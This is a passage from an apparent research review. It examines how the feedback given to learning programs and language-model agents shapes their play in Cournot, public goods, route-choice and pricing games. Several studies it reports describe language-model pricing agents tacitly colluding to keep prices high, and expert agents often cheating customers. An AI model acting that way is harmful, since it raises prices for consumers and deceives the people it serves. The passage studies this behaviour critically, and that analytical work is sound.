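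Both experiments added information on rivals' outputs and profits at the same time, so they cannot show which of the two mattered. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) compared 50 treatments, drawn from 18 oligopoly studies, in which groups had more than two members. On a scale where 0 is the Nash choice and 1 is the joint optimum, groups that saw each member's profit averaged −0.53, and groups that did not averaged 0.00. The gap for seeing individual choices was small, with averages of −0.19 for groups that saw them and −0.12 for groups that did not. These studies often gave both kinds of feedback together, which makes their effects hard to separate. But the paper's larger sample of public goods experiments, in which people contribute to a shared fund, shows a similar pattern. Once the analysis allowed for how much a contribution was worth to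 the group, seeing individual contributions raised giving by about 6 percentage points, and seeing individual payoffs lowered it by about 12.

Forty rounds may also be too few. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had 72 students play in groups of two or three for 1,200 four-second rounds, changing partners every 400 rounds. The students did not know the payoff formula but saw everyone's output and profit. The table gives the median output per firm.

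| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Price-taking outcome | 6 | 4 |
| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

The first 50 rounds reproduced the competitive results of earlier experiments. Output then fell, often reaching the Nash level after about 100 rounds and dropping below it. Pairs came close to the joint optimum, while groups of three ended well below the Nash quantity but far from full collusion.

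At first the students moved towards the output of the largest producer, which was also the most profitable. By the end they moved towards the average output of their rivals, regardless of profit. This matching rule punishes a firm that raises output, because the others soon produce more too, and forgives a firm that cuts back, because the others follow it down. It requires no knowledge of best replies, which the students never acquired. Friedman and colleagues suspect that low profits, and the discovery that everyone could earn far more, led the students to stop imitating the largest producer.

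Full transparency thus led the same groups first to the outcome Vega-Redondo predicted and then to the one Stigler would have expected. Four firms may not make the same transition, since it was already harder for three than for two. More information does not always increase cooperation in long games either. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, found that people with more information about their own payoffs cooperated less in the long run because they were less likely to adopt rules that favour cooperation.

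### What a learning program can use

The distinction between bandit and full-information feedback comes from research on online learning, in which a program improves its decisions as it goes. Suppose a firm in the b = 15 market produces 5 units while its rival produces 6. Bandit feedback shows the firm only its profit of 20. Full-information feedback also shows that 4.5 units would have earned 20.25 and 6 units would have earned 18.

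Aggregate history amounts to full-information feedback if the program knows the demand formula, because it can use its rivals' total output to calculate what the outputs it didn't choose would have earned. Without the formula, it has to try an output to find out what that output earns, as under own-results feedback.

Full transparency without the formula can mislead. The firm in the example sees that its rival produced 6 units and earned 24, but the firm itself would have earned only 18 by producing 6. An imitator mistakes the rival's payoff for what it would have earned from the same output. Full-information feedback would correct this error.

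Many online-learning methods aim to reduce regret, which is how much more the program would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight, its rivals' actions held fixed. Over T rounds this is

regret = maxₓ Σₜ π(x, yₜ) − Σₜ π(xₜ, yₜ),

where xₜ is the program's output in round t, yₜ is the rivals' total output and π is the program's profit. If two firms stay at the joint optimum, each has a regret of 3.52 per round, because 5.625 units would always have earned more against a rival that kept to 3.75. A program that drives its average regret to zero therefore cannot stay there. Holding the rival's output fixed leaves out retaliation, the very thing that makes collusion worthwhile.

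Such learning suggests a third possibility, that better feedback simply gets agents to the Nash equilibrium sooner. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies firms that see only the market price and their own output. Each firm estimates how its output affects the price as if it had no competitors, then sets its output based on that estimate, with random variation that fades over time. The firms nevertheless reach the Nash equilibrium if it is sufficiently stable. In simulations with two firms and slowly adjusting prices, publishing total output made them converge substantially faster.

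Q-learning also takes future profits into account, so Calvano and colleagues' programs, which saw both sellers' past prices, could learn that cheating leads to retaliation. Calzolari and colleagues, the same team, then tested Q-learning in Green and Porter's noisy market. Two programs each chose among 15 quantities between 70 and 105. Joint profit is highest when each produces 75, and the Nash equilibrium is 100 each. The price was 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus total output, and each program saw only the previous price.

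If both programs produce 75 units, the price is 160 when demand is strong and 140 when it is weak. If one of them raises its output to 95 while demand is strong, the price is also 140. About a third of all possible prices were ambiguous in this way.

The programs still learned to collude, although not fully, and their profits fell as monitoring became less precise. They responded to a low price with a price war, whether the low price came from a deviation or from weak demand. The wars were harshest at first and faded over several periods, much as in Green and Porter's theory, even though the programs remembered only one price. As in the earlier work, learning took hundreds of thousands of periods. The result supports the moderate form of the monitoring argument, since showing the programs a noisy price instead of their rivals' actions reduced collusion but did not prevent it.

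### Predictions that an experiment can separate

An experiment on this question needs at least three agents for aggregate history and full transparency to differ. With three agents in the b = 15 market, total output is 7.5 at the joint optimum, 11.25 at the Nash equilibrium and 15 at the price-taking outcome. The experimenter could give the agents the demand formula and compare aggregate history with full transparency that includes each rival's profit.

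| | Monitoring | Imitation | Best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output under full transparency | Moves towards 7.5 | Moves towards 15 | Stays near 11.25 |
| Effect of noisy demand | Makes transparency more valuable for collusion | None on who is copied, since all face the same price | Slows learning |
| Response when one agent produces more for a single round | The others produce more for a while, then return | The others copy the increase and keep it | The others produce less |

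For the last row, the experimenter must force an agent's output up for one round. Punishers and imitators both respond by producing more, so the next few rounds are the most useful for telling them apart. When the agent cuts back, imitators don't, because the larger outputs still earn more. Agents that match the average do cut back, as the students did late in the long experiment.

Another experimental condition could show agents their rivals' outputs but not their rivals' profits or costs. Agents need only the outputs to monitor each other, so collusion should persist, but imitation should weaken. If agents knew the costs, they could calculate the profits, and the comparison would no longer distinguish collusion from imitation.

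The experimenter should also report output in successive blocks of rounds. If the students had stopped after round 50, their results would have supported only imitation. An average over all 1,200 rounds would have hidden the change.

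## What agents do with no history, aggregate history and full transparency

No published experiment appears to have compared no history, aggregate history and full transparency for language-model agents in the same game. Comparing all three therefore requires combining studies that each change one part of the feedback, usually in different games and with different models. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) comes closest. It tests ten agents in six games, with feedback ranging from aggregate history to full transparency, but even the least informed agents see a summary of the previous round.

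### Two agents that can see each other

Yao and colleagues had two agents play the b = 15 Cournot game for ten rounds, and each could see what the other had produced. The table shows them moving from the Nash equilibrium to the joint optimum, with profits calculated from their quantities.

| Round | Agent 1's quantity | Agent 2's quantity | Agent 1's profit | Agent 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
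| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4 | 27.19 | 29 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.125 | 28.125 |

Agent 1 cut its output first, in round 2, before it had any sign that agent 2 would follow. This signal lowered agent 1's profit by only 1, because profit changes little near the best reply, and raised agent 2's profit by 5. Agent 2 cut its own output one round later, and from then on agent 1 earned more than it had at the start.

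The researchers then tested how agent 1 would react to cheating. In round 6 they set its rival's output to 5.625 units, the most profitable deviation from the joint optimum, and agent 1 raised its own output to 5. They next set the rival's output to 2.5, and agent 1 went back to 3.75. Yao and colleagues interpret this as tit-for-tat, a strategy in which a player cooperates after its rival cooperates and defects after its rival defects.

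The retaliation is weak evidence for that reading, because a selfish agent that expected its rival to produce 5.625 units again would also produce well above 3.75, at about 4.69. The return to 3.75 is stronger evidence. The best reply to a rival that produces 2.5 units is 6.25 units, which would have earned about 39. Agent 1 produced 3.75 and earned about 33, giving up a sixth of the profit it could have made that round.

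Cooperation weakened as the known end of the game approached. In round 9, agent 1 raised its output to 4.5 while its rival still produced 3.75. In the final round, one agent chose 5.25, the best reply to 4.5.

### What the fitted weights measure

Yao and colleagues summarise this behaviour by supposing that each agent maximises

Vᵢ = πᵢ + θ Σⱼ πⱼ − (γ/2) Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

where the sums run over the other agents. The weight θ measures how much agent i cares about the others' payoffs, and γ measures how much it dislikes producing a different quantity from them. With two agents and γ = 0, an agent that produces x units when it last saw its rival produce y must have

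θ = (15 − 2x − y)/y.

A θ of 0 means the agent plays its best reply, and a θ of 1 means it values its rival's profit as much as its own. Agent 1's cut from 5 units to 4 gives a θ of 0.4. Its θ then rises to 0.5, then 0.875, and reaches 1 once both agents produce 3.75. It drops to 0.6 in round 9, and the last-round choice of 5.25 gives 0. For the retaliation in round 6, the researchers assume θ has fallen to 0 and get a γ of 1.

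These weights describe the agents' choices but do not reveal their motives. Each choice gives one equation for two unknown weights, so the researchers must fix one weight before they can calculate the other. An agent that cared only about its own long-run profit would also get a θ of 1 if it produced 3.75 because it expected its rival to reciprocate.

The proposed rule for how θ changes over time also fits poorly. It makes θ proportional to the share of rounds remaining, so θ can be at most 0.6 in round 5 of 10, but the fitted value for that round was 1.

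Yao and colleagues base their conclusion about fairness on the reasoning the agents wrote before each move. The longest passage they print comes from a different game and reads more like a calculation of profit. In it, the agent decides to keep its bid low because it is already earning more than before and its rival will probably see that both would gain if the rival also bid low.

### When agents see only the total

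Yao and colleagues report that in groups of three or more, agents again learned to cooperate when they could see everyone's actions, but acted somewhat erratically when they saw only the sum of those actions.

This is surprising because an agent's profit depends only on its own quantity and the total. Monitoring theory does not explain it either, since the total is enough to detect cheating when demand is constant. Yao and colleagues infer that the agents have a built-in notion of fairness and are not entirely rational. If so, an agent that wants to match the others needs to see what each of them did.

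A simpler explanation may be that agents outside the transparent condition did not know how many opponents they had. Yao and colleagues define that condition as one in which agents observe both individual actions and the number of opponents. At the joint optimum each of n agents produces 7.5/n units, so an agent that does not know n can calculate its profit but not its share. The agents' written reasoning supports this explanation, because they noted that they could not reliably estimate joint payoffs when the number was unknown. However, the sample prompts include the number of agents, so it is unclear how often agents lacked it.

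The evidence for the comparison is weak. Yao and colleagues give no quantities, group sizes or number of runs for it. They used one model family, Google's Gemini Pro, and say that other models behave similarly but give no data.

The prompt may also have produced some of the cooperation. In the study's other game, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 in total, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half the resource each and earn 0.9. The agents learned to bid low, but their prompt included an explanation that lower bids all round would benefit everyone, a suggestion to use a very low bid as a signal, and instructions to match low bids and punish exploitation. The experiment therefore shows that the agents could carry out a cooperative strategy, but not that they could discover one themselves.

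For the Cournot game, Yao and colleagues print a plainer prompt asking each agent only to maximise its total profit over all rounds. They do not state which prompt produced the orderly run in the table. Agents with the plainer prompt changed their quantities very slowly, and their behaviour depended on their random first choices. When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they converged to the Nash equilibrium, so they were capable of finding best replies.

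Cooperation also depended on the two agents having similar values of b. When the values differed slightly, the agents still behaved symmetrically, but beyond a certain gap they switched abruptly to best replies. Rival firms rarely have identical costs, so two real sellers might not reach the joint optimum as easily as these agents did.

Price-setting experiments provide some independent evidence that agents can cooperate under full transparency. Bichler and colleagues found that some agents that could see their rivals' raw price histories could keep prices high even when the products were identical.

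### When seeing everyone makes a group worse off

Ilami and Heydari tested the same step, from aggregate history to full transparency, on a larger scale. Ten agents played for 20 rounds. Every agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result, such as the total contributed to a shared fund. They added between 0 and 90 observation links, each showing one agent the past actions of one other. With 90 links, every agent saw the past actions of all the others. They repeated each condition 12 times with qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model.

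The table shows the group's total payoff over the game, with later rounds discounted. The last column is the rank correlation between this total and the number of links. A positive value means groups tended to earn more with more links.

| Game | Aggregate history | Full transparency | Correlation with number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring an option of unknown value | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
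| Choosing numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Hunting a stag, which requires all ten agents | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Contributing to a public good | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Contributing to a project that pays only above a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| Going to a bar that is pleasant only if uncrowded | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

Transparency tended to help when agents' individual interests matched the group's, although the effect in the stag hunt was too small to distinguish from chance. Transparency hurt when agents could gain at the group's expense.

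The public goods game shows the damage most clearly. Each agent had 20 tokens per round and could keep or contribute them. A contributed token returned half a token to its owner but five tokens to the group in total. The totals in the table correspond to average contributions of about 13 tokens under aggregate history and 6 under full transparency. Ilami and Heydari write that the group did best with no information, by which they mean no observation links. Those agents still saw the total contributed in each round, so the result doesn't support hiding all history.

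The researchers attribute this to contagion. They found in the logs that agents in all six games adjusted their actions in response to the peers they could see. In the public goods game, mainly low contributions spread. An agent that contributes less than the others always earns more than they do in that round, as does the firm with the largest output in a Cournot market. The agents could not see payoffs through the links, but they knew the payoff formula and could have worked this out. They may equally have conformed to what they saw, or refused to give more than others gave.

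People have tended to react differently. In the public goods experiments that Fiala and Suetens pooled, seeing individual contributions raised giving.

In the bar game, an agent earned 10 for going if at most six of the ten went, lost 2 for going if more did, and earned 1 for staying at home. A group that always sent six agents would have earned about 820 over the game. Under full transparency the groups earned 125, slightly less than if everyone had stayed at home every round. They also did poorly under aggregate history, so full transparency worsened an existing problem. The researchers also worded the prompt to make the bar attractive, because they wanted attendance to fluctuate.

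Adding links did not always have a steady effect. In the threshold game, the total fell to 3,057 at 40 links, recovered to 3,572 at 70 and dropped to its lowest value at 90. Results varied widely between runs in the middle of this range, so the exact shape is uncertain, but comparing only the two extremes would not have shown the fall and recovery.

In the Cournot and public goods games, an agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff. Yet Yao and colleagues' agents and Ilami and Heydari's agents both behaved differently when they also saw who had done what. This transparency supported cooperation among the Gemini agents but undermined it among the qwen agents.

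The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. Gemini Pro is far more capable than the seven-billion-parameter model and may be better at recognising that restraint will bring higher payoffs later. At least some of the Gemini agents also had a prompt that taught them to reciprocate. Ilami and Heydari's result is better documented, but it covers only one small model and games whose payoffs they adjusted in pilot runs until information could make a difference. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to run both models in the same game with the same prompt.

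Trading experiments also suggest that more disclosure can help or hurt. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that too little information can prevent beneficial trades between language-model agents, while additional detail can make them compete harder over the gains.

### Own results against route counts

Goodyear and colleagues tested a smaller change, from feedback on each agent's own results to aggregate history. In each of 40 rounds, 18 agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose a route to the same destination. The experiment copies an earlier one with human participants. Each agent started every round with 400 points and paid its travel cost from them.

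The first network has two routes. A route with n drivers costs each of them 10n + 210, so in equilibrium nine drivers take each route and each driver's cost is 300.

The second network adds a free road that connects the congested halves of the two routes, letting drivers avoid the fixed cost of 210. A driver who takes this bridge route pays 10 points for every driver on each of the two congested segments. If nine drivers are on each old route, one who switches to the bridge route cuts their cost from 300 to 190. But if all 18 switch, each pays 360. Nobody can gain by leaving, because either old route would then cost 390. The new road has made every driver worse off, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

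The equilibrium of the second network is therefore worse for the drivers as a group. Total cost is lowest when only two to four drivers take the bridge route, at an average of about 298 per driver.

Goodyear and colleagues gave the agents their history in eight formats by varying three things. The agents saw either a full transcript of the game, including their own earlier answers, or a summary of the results. Their feedback was either payoffs or regrets, meaning how much higher their payoff would have been on the best route in that round. They saw either only their own choices or also the number of drivers on each route. The table shows the average number of drivers, out of 18, who took the bridge route.

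| Format of the history | Own choices and route counts | Own choices only |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, payoffs | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Full transcript, regrets | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| Summary, payoffs | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| Summary, regrets | 17.4 | 17.7 |

The paper labels these formats with codes such as S-PE and S-PO. Both are summaries with payoffs, but S-PE covers everyone's actions and S-PO covers only the agent's own. One key in the paper assigns the letters differently, but the results table uses them as described here.

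Agents that saw only their own choices were closer to the equilibrium in all four formats. The two payoff rows are the cleaner comparison, because regret also shows how well another route would have done. The human participants averaged 14.8 drivers on the bridge route, close to the 15.9 for agents that saw a summary of their own payoffs.

In the two-route network, telling agents how many drivers took each route gives them no information they couldn't calculate from their own payoffs. A driver earns 190 − 10n points, where n is the number of drivers on its route, so an agent that earned 60 points can infer that 13 drivers were on its route and five on the other. Even so, agents with summaries of their payoffs split more evenly between the two routes from round to round, and changed routes less often, when the prompt left the counts out.

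### Cooperation or confusion?

When agents saw full transcripts, payoffs and route counts, an average of only 4.7 took the bridge route, close to the two to four that would minimise the total cost. This at first looks like cooperation. If the agents had deliberately avoided the bridge route for the common good, showing them the counts would have encouraged cooperation.

The agents probably did not work out a sophisticated way to share the roads in the harder network, because they failed to spread out even in the two-route network. There, an even split is both the equilibrium and the best outcome for the group, so it suits cooperative and selfish agents alike. Yet with full transcripts, the emptier route carried only about 15 percent of the drivers, or roughly three out of 18. At a split of 15 to three, the average driver pays 340, compared with 300 at an even split.

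The agents' written reasons are consistent with this. In the three-route network, one agent that saw route counts avoided the roads that had been congested and chose a route nobody had used. In the two-route network, another predicted that drivers would leave the crowded route for the other one, and then decided to join them. Neither agent appealed to the group's interest. Goodyear and colleagues took these examples from one agent in the last round of one trial per format, so they illustrate the confusion but cannot show how common it was.

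When agents saw regret feedback, which showed how much they had lost by avoiding the bridge route, they moved towards that route in every format. Agents committed to keeping costs down for everyone would have had a reason to keep avoiding it. The simplest explanation is that many of the agents outside the equilibrium had not noticed that the bridge route was better for them.

Playing closer to equilibrium therefore reflected better individual reasoning here, even though it left the drivers with lower payoffs. The result comes from an older model. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, in which case showing them route counts might no longer destabilise their choices.

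### No history against short and long histories

In the network-effect game from *When Machines Meet Each Other*, 50 GPT-5 agents each decide whether to take part in something like a conference. An agent's payoff from taking part is its private value, between 0 and 49, plus β times the number of participants, minus the price. The strength of the network effect, β, is either 0.25 or 0.75.

Economic theory predicts that agents will expect a number of participants that proves correct when they act on it. For example, suppose β is 0.75 and the price is 42.49. If everyone expects 30 participants, exactly 30 agents gain by taking part, namely those with values of 20 or more.

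Before deciding, each agent forecast how many would take part. Without any history, the forecasts missed the equilibrium by a root mean squared error of 6.7 participants when the network effect was weak and 14.0 when it was strong. This measure gives extra weight to large misses. Agents expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones.

In the other conditions, the price changed over six rounds and the agents saw earlier attendance. The table shows the typical error with the shortest history (the previous round only) and with the longest.

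| Path of the price | Weak effect, one round | Weak effect, longest history | Strong effect, one round | Strong effect, longest history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Swinging, with smaller and smaller swings | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Swinging, with larger and larger swings | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

A long history reduced the error in almost every case, but a single round of history often left agents worse off than none. The price paths may explain this. When the price rises or falls steadily, equilibrium attendance changes by ten each round, so an agent that repeats the last figure is off by ten. When the price swings up and down by smaller and smaller amounts, equilibrium attendance goes from 0 to 50, then to 10, 40, 20 and 30, so the last figure is a very poor guide to the next. An agent with a longer record can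 work out how attendance responds to the price.

With shrinking swings and a strong network effect, even the full record left the error at 13.9, almost the same as with no history. *When Machines Meet Each Other* also reports the history lengths inconsistently, as one, three and six rounds in one place and one, seven and thirteen in another, although each game had only six rounds. The ranking of short and long histories is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many rounds an agent needs.

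It is also unclear whether the agents without history had enough information to calculate the equilibrium. They needed to know how the other agents' values were distributed, and the paper does not list this among the facts in the prompt. If they did not know it, their errors reflect missing information at least as much as poor reasoning, and past attendance would have helped by making up for the missing information.

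A market experiment with GPT-5.1 agents shows a different benefit of repeated play. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets like car repair, in which only the expert knows what the customer needs. In one-shot play, these markets mostly broke down unless there were liability rules or the experts' prompts made them value efficiency. When play lasted 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and customers came back. The experts still often cheated unless their prompts gave them some concern for others.

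This comparison changes two things at once, because agents in a repeated market both see past rounds and have future customers to win or lose. Measuring the effect of feedback alone would require repeating the game for every group and removing the record of past rounds from some agents' prompts.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), language-model agents used the record of play from before the game to guide their decisions. More collusive strategies tended to restore collusion even after a rival had exploited them.

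### Sharing information with some agents only

An operator can also let each agent see some of the others, a regime between aggregate history and full transparency. *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests this partial sharing in the Beer Game, a standard supply-chain simulation. A retailer orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a manufacturer. Deliveries take time, and each firm pays for unsold stock and unfilled orders. Small changes in customer demand can therefore cause large swings in orders further up the chain.

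The researchers compared chains in which no firms shared information, all four did, or only two neighbouring firms did. They ran each arrangement 32 times over 20 periods with three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B. Orders were significantly steadier in every arrangement with sharing, and sharing between two neighbours helped about as much as full transparency.

The paper is a short conference abstract and reports no effect sizes, so "comparable" effects could still differ considerably. The choice of model mattered, since DeepSeek's orders varied less than those of the other two models under every sharing arrangement. The result is also weak evidence about competitors, because firms in a supply chain are each other's customers and suppliers and all benefit from steadier orders, whereas sellers in the same market may use shared data to raise prices.

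Ilami and Heydari found that who sees whom can matter when agents are tempted to act against the group. They gave each group 40 observation links, arranged in one of four ways. In all three games with this temptation, groups split into two clusters with a narrow connection between them did worst, earning 13 to 33 percent less than groups with the best arrangement. The researchers suspect that harmful behaviour became established within each cluster, although they cannot rule out other explanations from their data. In the two coordination games, the arrangement made no significant difference.

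### The evidence by regime

The table lists the main findings under each feedback regime. The findings come from different games, so a difference between two rows could be due to the games rather than the regimes.

| Regime | What agents did | Game and model | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | Forecasts missed the equilibrium by about 7 to 14 participants out of 50 | Network-effect game, GPT-5 | Moderate; agents may have lacked information needed to find the equilibrium |
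| No history | Trade mostly broke down in one-shot play | Expert services, GPT-5.1 | Limited for feedback, because the repeated version also added future rounds |
| Own-results feedback | Came closer to equilibrium than with route counts, and switched less | Route choice, GPT-4o | Fairly consistent across formats, but one older model |
| Aggregate history | Forecasts improved with long records and often worsened with a single round | Network-effect game, GPT-5 | Moderate; clearest when prices moved in one direction |
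| Aggregate history | Groups played erratically | Cournot game, Gemini Pro | Weak; no figures, and agents may not have known the group's size |
| Aggregate history | Contributed about 13 of 20 tokens | Public goods game, qwen2.5:7b | Fairly strong for this model, with 12 runs |
| Partial sharing | Orders became steadier, with benefits similar to full transparency | Supply chain, three models | Moderate for the benefit of sharing, weak for the similarity |
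| Full transparency | Two agents reached the joint optimum and returned to it after a deviation | Cournot game, Gemini Pro | Weak; one detailed run, possibly with a prompt that encouraged cooperation |
| Full transparency | Contributed about 6 of 20 tokens | Public goods game, qwen2.5:7b | Fairly strong for this model, with 12 runs |

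## Setting the prompt, the memory and the form of the decision

Besides choosing which feedback a language model gets, whoever connects it to a market words its goal, chooses how to describe past rounds, decides whether it keeps notes, and sets the form and frequency of its decisions. These choices can reverse the outcome. Bichler and colleagues built different pricing agents on the same model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and had each compete with a copy of itself in their homogeneous market, where cost is 0.10 and the price ceiling, the most customers would pay, is 0.36. With one set-up, customers kept only 15 percent of the 0.26 difference, which implies an average price of about 0.32. With two others, they kept 95 percent, which implies an average of about 0.11, a competitive price in this market.

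Bichler and colleagues label each set-up with a code. P means the agent names one price, and D means it gives a probability distribution over prices. R means a raw history, and S means a summarised one. The number is how many periods pass between calls to the model.

| | P-R-1 | D-S-25 | D-S-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | One price | Probabilities for 21 prices | Probabilities for 21 prices |
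| History | Each of the last 100 periods | Summary of the last 75 periods | Summary of the last 150 periods |
| Rival's price | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Periods between calls | 1 | 25 | 50 |
| Stated objective | Long-run profit | Prices that perform well | Long-run profit |
| Carried to the next call | Notes | Notes and previous probabilities | Notes and previous probabilities |
| Self-play runs | 5 of 300 periods | 10 of 2,000 periods | 10 of 2,000 periods |
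| Customers' share of the gains | 15% | 95% | 95% |

### The objective and the time horizon

The neutral prompt for D-S-25 asks the agent to choose prices that perform well for its own product. The profit-oriented prompt, which comes from one of the two prompts Fish and colleagues compared, makes long-run profit the top priority and tells the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. D-S-50 had this prompt too and its prices still ended up competitive, so telling an agent to pursue long-run profit is not enough to produce high prices.

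The stated horizon can have a large effect on prices. With a recent closed-source model, Keppo and colleagues found that patient agents priced 57 percent above the two-seller Nash price, while myopic agents, whose objective covers only the current round, priced 29 percent below it. Neither group maximised its profit. The patient agents' average price was about 2.31, well above the joint optimum of 1.925, and if both sellers charged that average, their profit gain would be only about 15 percent. The myopic agents priced close to cost, although sellers with their objective should charge the Nash price.

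A single sentence about exploration in the prompt can also matter. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, compared neutral agents with "active" ones, whose prompt encouraged them to explore prices to increase profit. Two sellers offered similar products at a cost of 2 per unit. A seller that charged p while its rival charged r sold 1,400 − 200p + 100r units. Each seller earns 3,200 at the Nash price of 6 and 3,600 at the joint-optimum price of 8. The agents saw both sellers' results for the last 20 rounds and reviewed their strategy every 20 rounds.

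### The language of the prompt

Neves and Bussmann also translated the prompt into Portuguese. They ran Gemini 2.0 Flash in both languages and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, only in Portuguese. The table gives the two sellers' median prices and their average profit.

| Model and language | Neutral: prices | Neutral: profit | Active: prices | Active: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 6.80 and 6.20 | 3,178 | 7.30 and 7.30 | 3,371 |
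| Gemini, Portuguese | 7.10 and 7.00 | 3,495 | 8.30 and 8.30 | 3,557 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.49 and 7.36 | 3,425 | 7.01 and 8.90 | 3,311 |

Gemini charged more in Portuguese than in English, and its neutral agents' prices were far steadier in Portuguese. The neutral English agents had median prices above Nash but earned slightly less than the Nash profit, because their prices swung widely. Neves and Bussmann regard the high prices as tacit collusion, but that reading is hard to reconcile with profits below Nash. The active Sabiá agents also did not share the gains evenly, as the one that charged 7.01 earned twice as much as the one that charged 8.90.

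When active agents could exchange messages before setting prices, the difference between the languages reversed. Gemini's median prices were about 6.80 in English but 4.95 and 5.44 in Portuguese, below the Nash price. Neves and Bussmann's own figures contradict their statement that the Portuguese agents did better in this condition too.

All these numbers come from runs the researchers selected as representative, so the differences may partly reflect variation between runs. The results are a good reason to report the language of a prompt, but they do not show that Portuguese leads to higher prices.

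### The history and the notes

A raw history lists each period with the agent's price, sales and profit, and the rival's price if the agent may see it. Bichler and colleagues instead use a summary with one row for each price. Each row lists how many times the agent charged that price, the average sales and profit, how much profit varied, its trend, and when the agent last used the price.

The summary saves space but loses most of the order of events. Suppose an agent cuts its price from 0.30 to 0.25 in period 40 and its rival follows in period 41. In a raw history, the agent can see that the rival's cut came after its own. In the summary, it sees only how well each price has done, so it has little basis for expecting retaliation. Summaries also tended to bring agents closer to equilibrium in Goodyear and colleagues' route-choice game.

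When the rival's price is hidden, the agent's own sales in this market still show whether the rival charged more, less or the same. An agent that understands this can also infer that if it sold to everyone at 0.20, it would have sold to everyone at any lower price too.

In P-R-1, the agent replaces its old notes with new ones at every call, so it loses any lesson it doesn't copy. The D-S-25 and D-S-50 agents see their previous probabilities as well as their notes, which may encourage them to keep their old strategy. All these agents have notes, so comparing them cannot show what effect notes have.

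### The form and frequency of the decision

Calling a model every period is expensive, mainly because the prompt has to repeat the history each time. In a 400-round run by Neves and Bussmann, the two agents read about 1.77 million tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote only 24,000. A D-S-25 agent needs only 80 calls over 2,000 periods, because between calls a computer draws each period's price at random from the agent's latest distribution.

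Infrequent calls should make collusion harder because they delay punishment. Suppose two sellers share the homogeneous market at 0.36 and can revise their prices only every 25 periods. A seller that undercuts slightly at the start of a block earns nearly twice its usual profit for 25 periods before the other can respond. Grim trigger deters this only if δ²⁵ is at least one half, so δ must be at least 0.973 per period, compared with 0.5 when sellers can respond in the next period. With 50-period blocks, the threshold is 0.986.

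Having agents choose a probability distribution over prices could also weaken collusion, since a rival that sees one low price cannot tell a random draw from a deliberate cut. But an agent can still put all the probability on one price, so this doesn't force it to be unpredictable.

### Which choice made the difference?

To separate these influences, Bichler and colleagues started from P-R-1 in the logit market, where products differ, and changed parts of the set-up. They ran each version five times and measured the price on a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium price and 1 is the joint optimum.

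P-R-1 agents priced at about the joint optimum, and still did so when they had to choose from 21 fixed prices or give a distribution over those prices. Shortening the raw history did not lower prices either. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each roughly halved the index, and doing both lowered it further. The full D-S-50 set-up lowered the index to 0.13, equivalent to a price of about 1.53 instead of 1.925.

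What the agents saw therefore mattered more than whether they gave one price or a distribution. The agents' notes showed the same pattern. With raw histories and visible rival prices, at least 96 percent of notes discussed the rival, for instance how it might react or how to undercut it, whichever form the decision took. With summaries and hidden prices, the share was 3 to 6 percent. Summarising alone cut the price index by about half but reduced the share of notes discussing the rival only to 82 percent, so an agent that writes about its rival does not necessarily keep its price high.

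These tests do not isolate the cause of the original contrast. The P-R-1 and D-S-25 agents differ in every row of the first table, including the objective and the visibility of the rival's price. Comparing P-R-1 with D-S-50 removes the difference in objective but leaves the others. The step from hidden prices and summaries to the full D-S-50 set-up changes the form of the decision and also makes calls less frequent. The one-at-a-time changes were all made in the logit market, so they cannot show which choice made prices competitive in the homogeneous market. Results also varied widely between runs, and Bichler and colleagues warn against treating the effect sizes as precise.

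The way they chose the set-ups is another reason for caution. They picked D-S-25 from ten candidates partly because it had low regret and stayed close to Nash in self-play, so its competitive behaviour in self-play is partly a result of the selection. They picked D-S-50 for its high profits and prices, but only after discarding the candidates that did worst on regret and similar measures. Colluding sellers have high regret, so this filter may have removed the most collusive candidates.

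### A simple rule that imitates D-S-25

To find out how the D-S-25 agents arrive at low prices, Bichler and colleagues built a surrogate for the model, a short algorithm they call downward-biased belief search. After each block of periods, it does the following.

1. It updates a score for each price the agent used, giving recent profits more weight than old ones.
2. It finds the price that the agent used most often in the block and lowers the score of every price above it. The higher the price, the larger the reduction.
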